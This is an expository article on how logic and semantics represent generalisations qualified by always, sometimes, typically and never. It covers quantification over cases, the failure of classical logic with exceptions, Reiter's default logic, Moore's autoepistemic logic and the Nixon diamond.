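# Representing commonsense generalisations with always, sometimes, typically and never

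## Generalisations with exceptions and the operators that qualify them

Commonsense generalisations describe how things of some kind usually are or behave, such as "birds fly", "water is wet" and "university professors teach". People constantly use them to fill gaps in what they know about a particular bird or professor. Logicians, linguists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study how to represent these generalisations so that a person or a program can draw sensible conclusions. The main difficulty is that most of them have exceptions.

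Aristotle separated the exceptionless truths of science from practical generalisations that hold only "for the most part", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts, but for many centuries after him logicians seem to have worked only on deduction. Interest in generalisations with exceptions returned in the second half of the twentieth century, partly because AI researchers wanted programs to have everyday knowledge. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to logics in which a reasoner can withdraw conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) reports that researchers now regard that issue as the field's coming of age. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, also finds this kind of reasoning in medical diagnosis and in the interpretation of experiments.

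English marks the strength of a generalisation with an adverb. Here are four examples:

- Water is always wet.
- Birds typically fly.
- Dogs sometimes bite.
- Cats never drink coffee.

A reader who accepts that "water is always wet" can conclude that a new glass of water is wet, and no further fact about the glass will undo that conclusion unless the generalisation itself was false. Likewise, a reader who accepts that "cats never drink coffee" can conclude that the neighbour's new cat does not drink it. Almost nothing follows from "dogs sometimes bite" about the neighbour's new dog, except that the reader cannot rule out a bite on the ground that the animal is a dog. A reader who accepts that "birds typically fly" and learns that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, much as if the sentence had been "birds always fly", but only provisionally. If Tweety turns out not to fly, "birds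 typically fly" is still true.

A *case* is an individual, occasion or possible situation that a generalisation ranges over. The *restrictor* picks out the relevant cases, such as "birds" in "birds typically fly". Without its adverb, the sentence becomes a *generic*, "birds fly". An *exception* is a case that meets the restrictor but lacks the property, as a penguin does. A generalisation serves as a *default* when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about a case unless something shows that case to be an exception. Generics are easy to mistake for universal statements. Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, points out that even "snow is white", the stock example in philosophical discussions of truth, is a generic, because snow is normally white but some of it isn't.

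### Possible situations, knowledge and belief

Logicians treat many qualifying expressions as *modal operators*, which attach to a statement and indicate in which possible situations it holds, or who knows or believes it. A possible situation, which most of the literature calls a "possible world", is one complete way things could be. A statement is *necessary* if it holds in every possible situation and *possible* if it holds in at least one. For example, "every penguin is a bird" is necessary. "A cat drinks coffee" is possible even if no cat has ever done so, because we can describe a situation in which one does.

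Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, uses the same apparatus with a narrower set of situations. Its two main operators are K and B, where K<sub>a</sub>φ means that agent *a* knows that φ and B<sub>a</sub>φ means that *a* believes it. K<sub>a</sub>φ is usually defined as true if and only if φ holds in every situation compatible with the information *a* has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with a woman called Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither. Any hen there would cluck all the time, and any dog would never bark. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she knows that the yard contains either a hen only or a hen and a dog. The hen is there in both situations, so K<sub>Zoe</sub>(hen) is true. K<sub>Zoe</sub>(no dog) is false, because one of the two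 includes a dog. For all Zoe knows, there is a dog, written ¬K<sub>Zoe</sub>¬(dog).

Unlike knowledge, which entails truth (K<sub>a</sub>φ → φ), belief can be false. If Zoe takes the silence to mean that the yard is free of dogs, then B<sub>Zoe</sub>(no dog) is true, and it would still be true if a quiet dog were sitting there.

"Always", "sometimes" and "never" are not knowledge operators. "Cats never drink coffee" is about cats, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes. A claim about someone's knowledge needs an added operator, as in K<sub>Zoe</sub>(cats never drink coffee), which means that Zoe knows that cats never drink coffee and has a different truth condition. People sometimes group "always" and "never" with K, probably because they resemble it in form. "Always" covers all cases of some kind, and K covers all situations compatible with someone's information.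 Whether "typically" is a knowledge operator depends on what it means.

### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, handles "always" and "never" well. It fails with "typically" because of a property called *monotonicity*. Write Γ ⊨ φ for "φ follows from the set of premises Γ". Then:

If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ, for any further set of premises Δ.

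Adding premises never removes a conclusion. A sentence φ follows from a set of premises Γ, written Γ ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every situation in which all of Γ is true. If we add further premises Δ, any situation in which Γ and Δ are both true is still one in which Γ is true, so φ is true there too. This suits geometry, where no later discovery about triangles should cancel a theorem.

Now take Tweety, and represent "birds fly" as a universal statement:

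1. ∀x (Bird(x) → Fly(x))
2. Bird(Tweety)

From these it follows that Fly(Tweety). Then comes news that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins do not fly:

3. Penguin(Tweety)
4. ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Fly(x))

Given premises 3 and 4, a sensible person drops the conclusion that Tweety flies. Classical logic keeps it, because classical logic is monotonic, and premises 3 and 4 add the opposite conclusion. No situation makes all four premises true, so every statement follows from them, even one unrelated to birds. The only classical remedy is to give up a premise, and the obvious candidate is the first, since "all birds fly" is false. But learning about Tweety does not change the belief that most birds fly, as Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) remark in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. The reasoner keeps every old premise and still loses a conclusion. Reasoning in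 which that can happen is *nonmonotonic*.

The knowledge and belief operators, K and B, do not solve the problem of exceptions. Nobody can know that all birds fly, because it is false. Someone could believe it, but people who have heard of penguins don't, and they still expect the next bird to fly.

A more promising repair is to write the exceptions into the rule:

∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Kiwi(x) ∧ ¬Nestling(x) ∧ …) → Fly(x))

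One problem is completing the list of exceptions, which would have to cover broken wings, oil spills and kinds of mishap that no one has yet met or imagined. Exceptions also have exceptions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonmonotonic logic gives the example that mammals by and large do not fly, but bats do, except for baby bats, which cannot fly yet.

Even a complete list of exceptions would be of little use, as Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) show in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. This seems the more damaging objection, because no amount of diligence removes it. Their example is the rule that professors teach, with department chairs among the exceptions. To apply the amended rule to Professor Jones, one must first establish that she is not a chair and rule out every other exception on the list. Usually one knows only that she is a professor, which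 is exactly when one wants the rule to give an answer. Similarly, given only Bird(Tweety), the amended rule yields no conclusion about flight, while the plain universal rule implies that every bird flies, including the exceptions. People assume that Tweety is no exception until they learn otherwise. A monotonic logic cannot represent this, because adding information never invalidates a conclusion already drawn.

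### One hundred birds and three readings of "typically"

Suppose that in a flock of 100 birds, 85 fly and 85 build nests. Five of the birds, including Tweety, are penguins, and none of the five flies. Of the 15 birds that do not fly, the ten that are not penguins may be nestlings or have broken wings. Between 70 and 85 birds both fly and build nests. The number is 85 if the same birds do both. If every bird does at least one, the 15 that do not fly are different from the 15 that do not build nests, which leaves 70 that do both.

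What would it take for "birds typically fly" to be true here? There are at least three answers.

**A high share of cases have the property.** On this reading the sentence is a statistical claim, which requires choosing a threshold, though 85 in 100 is presumably enough. A reasoner who relies on it might well conclude only that Tweety probably flies, rather than that Tweety flies. Delgrande reports a similar contrast from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who held that probabilistic reasoning puts the caution in the conclusion, while nonmonotonic reasoning puts it in the step that leads there.

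**The most normal cases have the property.** This reading requires a normality ordering, which ranks situations or individuals from more to less normal. "Birds fly" is true if birds fly in the most normal situations that contain birds, regardless of how many birds fly overall. Broken wings and oil spills make a situation less normal, so birds that cannot fly because of them are not counterexamples.

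**One may assume the property when nothing known contradicts it.** Raymond Reiter, whose default logic was one of the systems in the 1980 issue, explained "most birds can fly" as a rule for inferring that a given bird can fly if there is no information to the contrary. Default rules formalise this idea by allowing the inference only when the reasoner's information does not rule it out.

The three readings can give different results when the flock changes. Suppose a storm breaks the wings of 60 of the 85 flyers. Only 25 birds in 100 now fly, so "birds typically fly" is false of this flock on the first reading. It remains true on the second, because such a storm is not normal. On the third, the result depends on the observer. One who has not heard about the storm may go on assuming that any given bird flies. Oddly, an observer who has heard about it but does not know which birds it struck may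 do the same, at least when she considers a single bird with no visible injury, because nothing she knows contradicts the assumption about that bird.

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, emphasise the difference between the statistical and the assumption-based reading. They restate the latter as a proposition: if x is a bird and it is consistent with the available information that x flies, then x flies. In the original flock most birds fly, but this proposition is false if the observer has missed any of the 15 non-flyers. It can also be true when "most birds fly" is false. If only three birds in the flock fly and the observer has a complete list of the 97 that don't, then every bird she can consistently assume to fly does fly. Denecker and colleagues complain that some researchers nevertheless treat the two statements as synonyms.

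Their argument applies to the proposition, but one can also treat the third reading as a policy, which can be more or less reliable but is neither true nor false. An observer who knows only that each animal is a bird will conclude that all 100 fly and be right about 85 of them. If she can recognise the penguins and knows that they do not fly, she will assume that the other 95 fly and be wrong about ten of them.

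Only the third of the three readings is strictly epistemic, because it alone mentions what someone knows or does not know. Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, built a logic for this type of reasoning and called it autoepistemic because it models an ideally rational agent who reasons about his own beliefs. Someone can also know facts about shares or normality. Zoe may know that most birds fly, for example, but then a K in front of the sentence expresses her knowledge, rather than "typically".

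Delgrande uses this point to argue about what "birds fly" means. If all believers vanished, birds would still fly and the sentence would still be true, so he concludes that its meaning cannot depend on what anyone may assume. He also rejects the statistical reading, because "birds fly" would remain true even if someone held down every bird. He considers a reading on which the prototypical bird flies, but sets it aside because default reasoning involves more than similarity to a best example. He adopts the remaining reading, normality. The argument from believers looks sound. The one from birds held down is less decisive here, because it concerns the bare generic. If every bird had been pinned to the ground for years, someone might agree that birds fly but still hesitate over "birds typically fly", which seems to depend more on what actually happens.

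The third reading is still useful even if Delgrande is right about meaning. Someone who accepts that birds normally fly, or that most of them do, still has to decide what to conclude about Tweety, and neither generalisation settles that. They can decide by assuming that a bird flies until something contradicts it, and either generalisation gives them a reason to adopt that policy.

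## Always, sometimes and never as quantifiers over cases

"Always", "sometimes" and "never" are much easier to define than "typically". *Adverbs of Quantification* (Lewis 1975) is the usual starting point. Lewis sorted adverbs into six groups of near-synonyms, headed by "always", "sometimes", "never", "usually", "often" and "seldom". "Typically" isn't on the list. "Normally" and "ordinarily" appear in the "usually" group, but in brackets, because Lewis thought they differed in meaning from "usually" in ways he did not intend to discuss. His account therefore bears on the statistical reading of "typically" but doesn't cover normality.

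### What the adverbs count

Lewis thought it too simple to say that these adverbs quantify over times, so that "always" means "at all times". "The fog usually lifts before noon here" is about most days, not most moments, so the times must at least include longer stretches. "A quadratic equation usually has two different solutions" isn't about times at all. Lewis considered reading it as a claim about someone who contemplates equations one after another and finds two solutions most of the time, but nobody could get through them all, and the equations that people do contemplate are unrepresentative. Suppose a simple equation is one whose coefficients could each be written out in under 10,000 pages. Presumably every equation that anyone ever contemplates is simple, so "quadratic equations are always simple" would be true on this reading, even though almost no quadratic equations are simple in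 this sense.

Lewis concluded that the adverbs quantify over cases. A case in his sense is a way of giving values to the variables in the restrictor, as Menéndez-Benito (2007) explains in *Bare Plurals as Indefinites*. "Birds always fly" has one variable, so each bird is a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* discusses an example with two variables, "people usually are grateful to firemen who rescue them". Each case is a person paired with a fireman who rescued that person.

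Every such sentence then has three parts:

Adverb (restrictor) (property)

"Birds always fly" becomes Always (x is a bird) (x flies). "If an animal is a bird, it always flies" has the same form, because the if-clause supplies the restrictor. Let A be the set of cases that satisfy the restrictor and B the set of cases that have the property. Then:

- Always (A) (B) is true if and only if every case in A is in B.
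- Sometimes (A) (B) is true if and only if at least one case in A is in B.
- Never (A) (B) is true if and only if no case in A is in B.

"Usually" fits the same pattern if it means that more cases in A are inside B than outside it. In the flock of 100 birds of which 85 fly, "always" and "never" are false, while "sometimes" and "usually" are true. If the restrictor is "penguin" instead, "never" is true.

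What counts as one case matters more for "usually" than for "always", "sometimes" or "never". Barker discusses the sentence "usually, if a woman owns a dog, she is happy" in *Presuppositions for proportional quantifiers*. Suppose nine happy women own one dog each, and one unhappy woman owns 50. If a case is a pair of a woman and her dog, only 9 of the 59 cases involve a happy woman, so the sentence is false. If a case is a woman, 9 of the 10 cases involve a happy woman, so the sentence is true, which seems the more natural result. With any of the other three words in place of "usually", both ways of counting give the same answer. Anyone who reads "typically" statistically has the same problem as with "usually".

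### Duals and empty restrictors

"Never" is "always" with the property negated, so birds never drink coffee if and only if they always fail to drink it. "Sometimes" is the denial of "never", so "birds sometimes fly" is equivalent to "it is not the case that birds always fail to fly". This makes "always" and "sometimes" *duals*, meaning that each is equivalent to the other with a negation before and after it. Necessity and possibility are also duals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* notes, because their definitions use "all" and "some". Similarly, the dual of "Zoe knows that" is "for all Zoe knows".

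"Always" implies "sometimes" only if the restrictor has cases. There are no unicorns, so no unicorn fails to fly, and "unicorns always fly" is true by the definition above. "Unicorns never fly" is also true, but "unicorns sometimes fly" is false. Aristotle avoided this result by taking "all A are B" to imply that there are As. English speakers may do something similar. Yang (2022) adopts a constraint from the linguist de Swart that the restrictor of an adverb like "always" must pick out more than one case. This would help explain why "when Mary knows French, she knows it well" sounds wrong and "when Mary speaks French, she speaks it well" does not. If the constraint is right, "always" implies "sometimes" in the sentences people naturally use. The designer of a knowledge base can't rely on this implication, because a rule may concern a class that turns out to have no members.

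"Typically" is weaker than "always" and stronger than "sometimes", at least on the statistical reading. If there are birds and all of them fly, then most of them fly, and if most fly, some fly. On the normality reading, the inference from "typically" to "sometimes" is less secure. If a storm grounded every bird, it would still be true that birds normally fly, even though none did. The inference holds again if the cases include possible birds as well as actual ones.

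By the recipe above, the dual of "typically" is "not typically not". Suppose "typically" requires more than 80% of cases. Then "birds typically don't sing" is false if at least 20% of birds sing, so the dual means "in at least 20% of cases". English has no settled adverb for this, though "it is not unusual for birds to sing" comes close. *Modelling Default and Likelihood Reasoning as Probabilistic Reasoning* (Buntine, 1990) treats "by default" and "likely" as duals, with "likely" meaning "reasonably possible", which is weaker than its everyday sense. In its example, a coin tossed twice is likely to land heads both times, although the chance is only one in four and the outcome is not typical. The coin could also land on its side, but this is merely possible.

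"Typically" and "likely" have different effects in a chain of reasoning. Suppose friends who have travelled to Australia are likely to have visited Sydney, and visitors to Sydney typically see the Harbour Bridge and are likely to visit Bondi Beach. Buntine concludes that the friends are likely to have seen the bridge and less likely to have been to the beach. If "typically" means at least 80% of cases and "likely" at least 20%, the chance could be as low as 16% for the bridge and 4% for the beach. Buntine's logic uses orders of magnitude, so seeing the bridge still counts as likely.

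### Narrowing the restrictor

If birds always have feathers, then white birds always have feathers. An "always" generalisation stays true when we narrow its restrictor, because if every case in a set meets a condition, so does every case in any subset. The same is true of "never". A "sometimes" generalisation may not stay true when we narrow its restrictor, since dogs sometimes bite but it doesn't follow that toothless dogs do. It does stay true when we widen the restrictor, so if terriers sometimes bite, then dogs sometimes bite.

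"Typically" survives neither. Birds typically fly and penguins don't. In the other direction, penguins typically swim, but it doesn't follow that birds typically swim.

Exceptions enter the logic when we learn more about a case, which narrows the restrictor we can apply to it. If we know that Tweety is a bird and then learn that Tweety is a penguin, the restrictor narrows from "bird" to "bird and penguin". A conclusion based on "always" still holds after this change, but one based on "typically" may not. The universal statement "all birds fly" gave the wrong answer about Tweety because it continues to apply however much the restrictor is narrowed.

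Forbidding the step would be too strict, however. Most people who accept that birds fly would also accept that white birds fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list this inference among patterns from the study of default reasoning, as reasonable but open to defeat. The share of birds that fly can't justify it alone, because if 85 in 100 birds fly, the 15 that don't could be exactly the white ones. A logic for "typically" should therefore allow the step to white birds and block the step to penguins, and it needs something besides that share to distinguish the two cases.

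### Why an ordinary conditional cannot replace the restrictor

Without restrictors, the adverb ranges over all animals, and the right connective between "is a bird" and "flies" depends on the adverb. "Always" works with the standard conditional of classical logic, A → B, which is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. "For every animal, if it is a bird, it flies" therefore has the right truth condition. "Sometimes" and "never" need "and" instead, so the "sometimes" sentence becomes "some animal is a bird and flies". With the conditional, it would be "for some animal, if it is a bird, it flies", which is true if there is a single cat, because a cat is not a bird.

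No such repair exists for "usually". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 animals are birds and that no bird flies. "If it is a bird, it flies" still holds of the 900 other animals, so "for most animals, if it is a bird, it flies" is true. The version with "and", "most animals are birds and fly", would be false even if every bird flew, because only 100 of the animals are birds. As von Fintel (1998) puts it in *Quantifiers and 'If'-Clauses*, such a sentence is too easy to make true with the conditional and too hard with "and".

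No other connective does better if its result depends only on the truth or falsity of its two parts. If none of the 900 other animals flies, such a connective must treat them all alike. Either it counts all 900, which are a majority regardless of the birds, or it counts none of them, and the total can never exceed the 100 birds. A textbook chapter, also titled *Generalized Quantifiers*, reaches the same conclusion about "most dogs are domestic". For example, "if and only if" fails in a universe of three wild dogs and many seagulls, because each seagull is neither a dog nor domestic and so satisfies the formula.

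A restrictor limits the count to the 100 birds. Lewis therefore held that the "if" in these sentences has no meaning apart from the adverb whose cases it restricts. *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics* (Kratzer 2021) describes how this idea inspired Kratzer's more general view of conditionals, on which if-clauses restrict operators and "if" is not a connective.

Breul, in *If a man buys a horse*, rejects this argument and defends the ordinary conditional against an example of Kratzer's. The example has a million events, of which 2,000 are horse sales. Buyers pay by cheque in 1,990 of these sales and in cash in ten. "Usually, if a man buys a horse, he pays in cash" is plainly false, yet the conditional inside it is true of 998,010 events. Breul replies that we should compare this number with 999,990, the number of events for which the rival conditional, "if a man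 buys a horse, he pays by cheque", is true. On this comparison the sentence is false, because the cash conditional is true of fewer events.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 998,000 events without a horse sale are on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. That leaves ten against 1,990, the same count that the restrictor gives directly. The choice of rival also matters. If 800 buyers paid cash, 700 paid by cheque and 500 by card, cash would beat each rival separately even though most buyers did not pay cash. The comparison gives the right answer only if the rival is "he does not pay cash". Von Fintel mentions another approach, from the logician Nuel Belnap, in which a conditional has a third truth value when its if-part is false. If the adverb ignores cases with that value, the 900 other animals are not counted, so this approach seems to be equivalent to the restrictor.

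### "More than half" in first-order logic

Many knowledge bases use parts of first-order logic, which has "every", "some", "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and identity. First-order logic can express "always", "sometimes" and "never" over cases, but Barwise and Cooper (1981) proved in *Generalized quantifiers and natural language* that it can't express "more than half of the As are Bs".

A first-order sentence can count only up to a limit fixed by its length. In a flock of exactly 100, "more than half fly" is equivalent to "at least 51 fly", which can be written as a very long first-order sentence. Westerståhl's *Quantifiers* gives the example of stating that a set has exactly 18 members, which takes 19 variables. The theorem rules out only a single first-order sentence that would be correct for flocks of every size.

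Here is one way to see why there is no such sentence. Suppose someone proposes a sentence with at most ten quantifiers nested inside one another. Compare two flocks:

- Flock 1 has 11 birds that fly and 10 that don't.
- Flock 2 has 10 birds that fly and 11 that don't.

Each nested quantifier lets the sentence pick out one more bird. Whichever bird we pick from one flock, we can pick a bird from the other that matches it in whether it flies and whether it has already been picked. Each flock has at least ten flyers and ten non-flyers, so we can't run out of matching birds in ten picks. The proposed sentence is therefore true of both flocks or of neither. But more than half of the birds fly in Flock 1 and not in Flock 2, so the sentence doesn't mean "more than half fly". For a sentence with more nested quantifiers, the same argument works with larger flocks.

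Barwise and Cooper also proved a stronger result, which Geurts distinguishes from the first in *Unary quantification revisited*. Even if we add to first-order logic a quantifier that means "more than half of everything", we still can't define "more than half of the birds". The example of the 1,000 animals suggests why. If there are enough other things besides the birds, those things determine what is true of more than half of everything, however the birds divide.

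The qualifiers also differ in how much memory a machine needs to check them. If a machine reads a list with a 1 for each bird that flies and a 0 for each that doesn't, it can check "always" by remembering only whether it has met a 0. To check "more than half", it has to keep track of how far one group is ahead of the other, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Johan van Benthem's theorem that the quantifiers definable in first-order logic are exactly those that a particularly simple kind of finite-memory machine can check.

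*If-Clauses and Probability Operators* extends the restrictor analysis to probability. Among the 1,000 animals with no flying birds, a randomly chosen animal has at least a 90% chance of satisfying "if it is a bird, it flies", but the probability that it flies given that it is a bird is zero. Lewis proved elsewhere that, except in trivial cases, no conditional statement has a probability that always equals the corresponding conditional probability. The paper suggests that this is the same kind of inexpressibility as with "most".

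Adding a restricted quantifier "more than half" to first-order logic makes the statistical reading expressible, but the logic remains monotonic and doesn't produce default conclusions. The premises "more than half of the birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" don't determine whether Tweety flies, because both can be true even if Tweety is one of the birds that don't.

### Knowing that there are exceptions

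The order of a quantifier and a knowledge operator also makes a difference. Suppose that someone has told Zoe that exactly 85 of the 100 birds fly, and that she knows nothing else about the flock. She knows that some birds do not fly:

K<sub>Zoe</sub> ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Fly(x))

There is no particular bird of which she knows this, so the following is false:

∃x K<sub>Zoe</sub> (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Fly(x))

There are about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose the 15 birds that do not fly, and each gives a situation compatible with Zoe's information. Every situation contains birds that don't fly, but no particular bird fails to fly in all of them. If Zoe later learns that Tweety can't fly, the second formula becomes true. The second formula implies the first, but not the other way round.

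She can identify an exception and set it aside only if she has knowledge of the second kind. Until she has it, for any single bird she can still assume that it flies, as the observer could after the storm, but the 100 assumptions together contradict what she knows.

### The generic operator

"Birds fly" has no adverb at all. Linguists often assume that such a sentence contains an unpronounced operator, Gen, in the place where an adverb would go. Kirkpatrick and Sterken, following Krifka and colleagues (1995), write the general form with a restrictor and a *matrix*, which is the part that ascribes the property:

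Gen[x] (Bird(x); Fly(x))

This means roughly that if x is a bird then, typically, x flies. According to Kirkpatrick and Sterken, no known language has a spoken marker dedicated to Gen.

The notation is useful because it shows which part of a generic is the restrictor, which is not always clear from the words alone. Menéndez-Benito discusses the sentence "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". If "typhoons" is the restrictor, the sentence means that typhoons in general come from there. If "this part of the Pacific" is the restrictor, it means that typhoons tend to form there, though they may form in many other places too. A program that extracts generalisations from text has to choose between these readings, since only the first supports a guess about where a given typhoon began.

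Gen marks a place in the sentence but has no agreed truth condition. It can't simply mean "most", because Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard "Canadians are right-handed" as false even though most Canadians are. Some linguists, including Irene Heim, treat the unpronounced operator in sentences like "if a man owns a donkey, he beats it" as a modal, so that it ranges over possible situations as well as the men and donkeys that exist. If Gen works the same way, "birds fly" can be true even while someone is holding down every bird.

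## Typically as what may be assumed when nothing known contradicts it

People who cannot say what would make "birds typically fly" true may still have a rule for using it. Reiter (1979) proposed a logic of such rules in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, an early version of the paper published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1980.

Default rules do not suit every generalisation. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, distinguish two senses of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" is purely statistical, and someone who accepts it would not want to assume that a voter called Maureen prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also describes a normal bird, so people will assume that a bird called Polly flies. They test for the second sense by replacing "most" with "typically", which sounds wrong in the sentence about voters. Default logic is meant for sentences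 in which the replacement sounds right.

### Default rules and extensions

A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of default rules. The rule for birds is:

Bird(x) : Fly(x) / Fly(x)

The part before the colon is the *prerequisite*, which the reasoner must already believe. The part after the colon is the *justification*, which must be consistent with her beliefs. The part after the slash is the *conclusion*, which she may then believe. So if she believes that Tweety is a bird, and nothing she believes implies that Tweety does not fly, she may believe that Tweety flies, even if she has no list of exceptions.

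There is a complication. The justification has to be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, and she does not know what that is when she starts. A rule that looks safe at the first step may conflict with a conclusion she draws at the fifth. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of beliefs and check whether the facts and rules reproduce it. For any guess E, let Out(E) be the smallest set such that:

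- Out(E) contains every fact in W.
- Out(E) contains everything that follows from its own members in classical logic.
- If the prerequisite of a default is in Out(E) and its justification is consistent with E, then its conclusion is in Out(E).

E is an *extension* if Out(E) = E. In mathematical terms, E is a fixed point of Out.

Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. There are three kinds of guess:

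- E leaves open whether Tweety flies. The justification is consistent with E, so Out(E) contains Fly(Tweety) and differs from E.
- E contains ¬Fly(Tweety). The rule doesn't apply, and the facts alone don't imply ¬Fly(Tweety), so Out(E) lacks it and again differs from E.
- E contains the facts, Fly(Tweety) and whatever follows from them. The rule applies and Out(E) = E.

The third guess is the only extension, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. If the reasoner then learns the fact Penguin(Tweety), the facts imply ¬Fly(Tweety), so every extension must contain it, and the justification Fly(Tweety) is no longer consistent. The only extension now contains the facts and their consequences, so the reasoner no longer believes that Tweety flies.

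Before the news about Tweety, the extension also contained ¬Penguin(Tweety), because no penguin flies. With more facts about exceptions, it would also contain the statements that Tweety is not an ostrich and not dead. Reiter and Criscuolo did not want a program to work through all of these each time it considered a bird. Checking consistency is a practical problem because no general procedure can be relied on to confirm that a set of first-order statements is consistent, even when it is. They suggested that the program start from what is known about Tweety and look for a chain of facts that leads to "does not fly". If it finds no such chain within a certain number of steps, the assumption is probably consistent.

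Some default theories have no extension. An example is a theory consisting only of a rule with no prerequisite, justification p and conclusion ¬p. If a guess at the extension is consistent with p, the rule applies and adds ¬p, which the guess lacks. If the guess contains ¬p, the rule doesn't apply, so nothing supports ¬p. A theory always has an extension when every rule is *normal*, meaning that its justification and conclusion are the same, as in the rule for birds.

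### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Moore's autoepistemic logic turns the rule into a statement that the agent believes. It uses an operator L, where Lφ means "I believe that φ":

Bird(Tweety) ∧ ¬L¬Fly(Tweety) → Fly(Tweety)

In words, if Tweety is a bird and I do not believe that Tweety doesn't fly, then Tweety flies. Moore left out quantifiers, so the agent needs one such statement for each bird. L is like the belief operator B for an agent with perfect insight into his own beliefs.

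This logic also works by guessing and checking. A *stable expansion* of a set of premises is a set T that contains exactly what follows in classical logic from:

- the premises,
- Lφ for every φ in T, and
- ¬Lφ for every φ not in T.

Let the premises be Bird(Tweety) and the statement above. A stable expansion T of these premises cannot contain ¬Fly(Tweety), because nothing in the premises supports it. T therefore contains ¬L¬Fly(Tweety), from which Fly(Tweety) follows, so the agent believes that Tweety flies. If he learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, he believes ¬Fly(Tweety), which makes the if-part of the statement false.

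Moore thought that this kind of reasoning differed from reasoning with "most birds fly". He believed that he had no older brother, because he would have known about one and he knew of none. If he did have an older brother, his premise that he would have known about one would be false. By contrast, someone might reason that most MIT graduates are eldest sons and that he, an MIT graduate, is therefore probably one too. Both of his premises could be true even if he had three older brothers.

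Moore's conclusions can still disappear when the agent learns more. He compared L to the word "I". Just as the truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it, the truth of ¬L¬Fly(Tweety) depends on whose beliefs it is about and what those beliefs are.

A stable expansion can contain a belief that supports only itself. Suppose the only premise is "if I believe p, then p":

Lp → p

In one stable expansion, the agent doesn't believe p, so the premise gives him no reason to believe it. In another, he does believe p, so the expansion also contains Lp, and p follows from Lp and the premise, with no support outside the belief itself.

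Denecker and colleagues think such beliefs are sometimes reasonable. A patient who believes she is getting better may become optimistic, and her optimism may make her better. But if Lp means that p can be derived from the premises, the second expansion is clearly wrong, because p could be derived only by first assuming it. Default logic avoids the problem. A rule with prerequisite p, a trivially true justification and conclusion p has one extension, which does not contain p. Reiter tests prerequisites against the set that the rules are building and uses the guess only for justifications, while Moore uses the guess for both.

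This difference explains an old puzzle about how the two logics are related. In 1988 Kurt Konolige translated default rules into Moore's language. The rule for Tweety became:

L Bird(Tweety) ∧ ¬L¬Fly(Tweety) → Fly(Tweety)

The extensions of a default theory do not always match the stable expansions of its seemingly obvious translation into Moore's language. Denecker and colleagues show that the translation is correct if we also apply Reiter's stricter test to Moore's language, and conclude that Reiter captured Moore's idea more accurately than Moore himself.

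### Only knowing

The agent concludes that Tweety flies partly because he has no other information about Tweety. Moore's definition of a stable expansion takes this into account, but no sentence in his language expresses it. In 1990 Hector Levesque added an operator O for "all I know is that". Lφ is true if φ holds in every situation compatible with the agent's beliefs. For Oφ to be true, every situation in which φ holds must also be compatible with those beliefs.

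Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it, illustrates the difference between K and O. If she knows that there is a hen in the yard (K), she may or may not know whether there is a dog. If *all* she knows is that there is a hen (O), it follows that she does not know whether there is a dog.

Let θ stand for Bird(Tweety) together with the autoepistemic statement about Tweety. The following are then both logical truths:

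- Oθ → L Fly(Tweety)
- O(θ ∧ ¬Fly(Tweety)) → L¬Fly(Tweety)

Neither stops being true when we add premises, so the logic of O is monotonic in this sense. When the agent learns that Tweety doesn't fly, Oθ becomes false, because θ is no longer all he knows. We can describe the self-supporting belief in the same language. An agent for whom O(Lp → p) is true either knows only p or knows nothing beyond logical truths.

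"All I know" has more than one precise definition. Suppose the only premise is Lp, "I believe p". On Levesque's definition, no state of belief fits, because the premise requires a belief in p but gives no support for p. Denecker and colleagues point out that Halpern and Moses's logic of minimal knowledge allows the state in which the agent believes only p and its consequences.

### The Nixon diamond

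What should the reasoner believe when two defaults conflict? Reiter and Criscuolo discuss a man called John who is both a Quaker and a Republican. The example is now better known with Richard Nixon in John's place, as the *Nixon diamond*. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not:

- Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

If the guess contains Pacifist(Nixon), only the Quaker rule applies, so the rules reproduce the guess. If it contains ¬Pacifist(Nixon), only the Republican rule applies, and the rules again reproduce the guess. A guess that contains neither fails, because both rules would then apply. There are therefore two extensions.

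A *credulous* reasoner adopts one extension, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what all extensions share. Adopting one extension gives a definite and consistent answer, but the information gives no reason to prefer that extension to the other. Denecker and colleagues remark that one might as well toss a coin. The sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, and Reiter and Criscuolo want the same result for John. Yager (2013), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory*, builds a different system that returns "unknown" when both rules apply.

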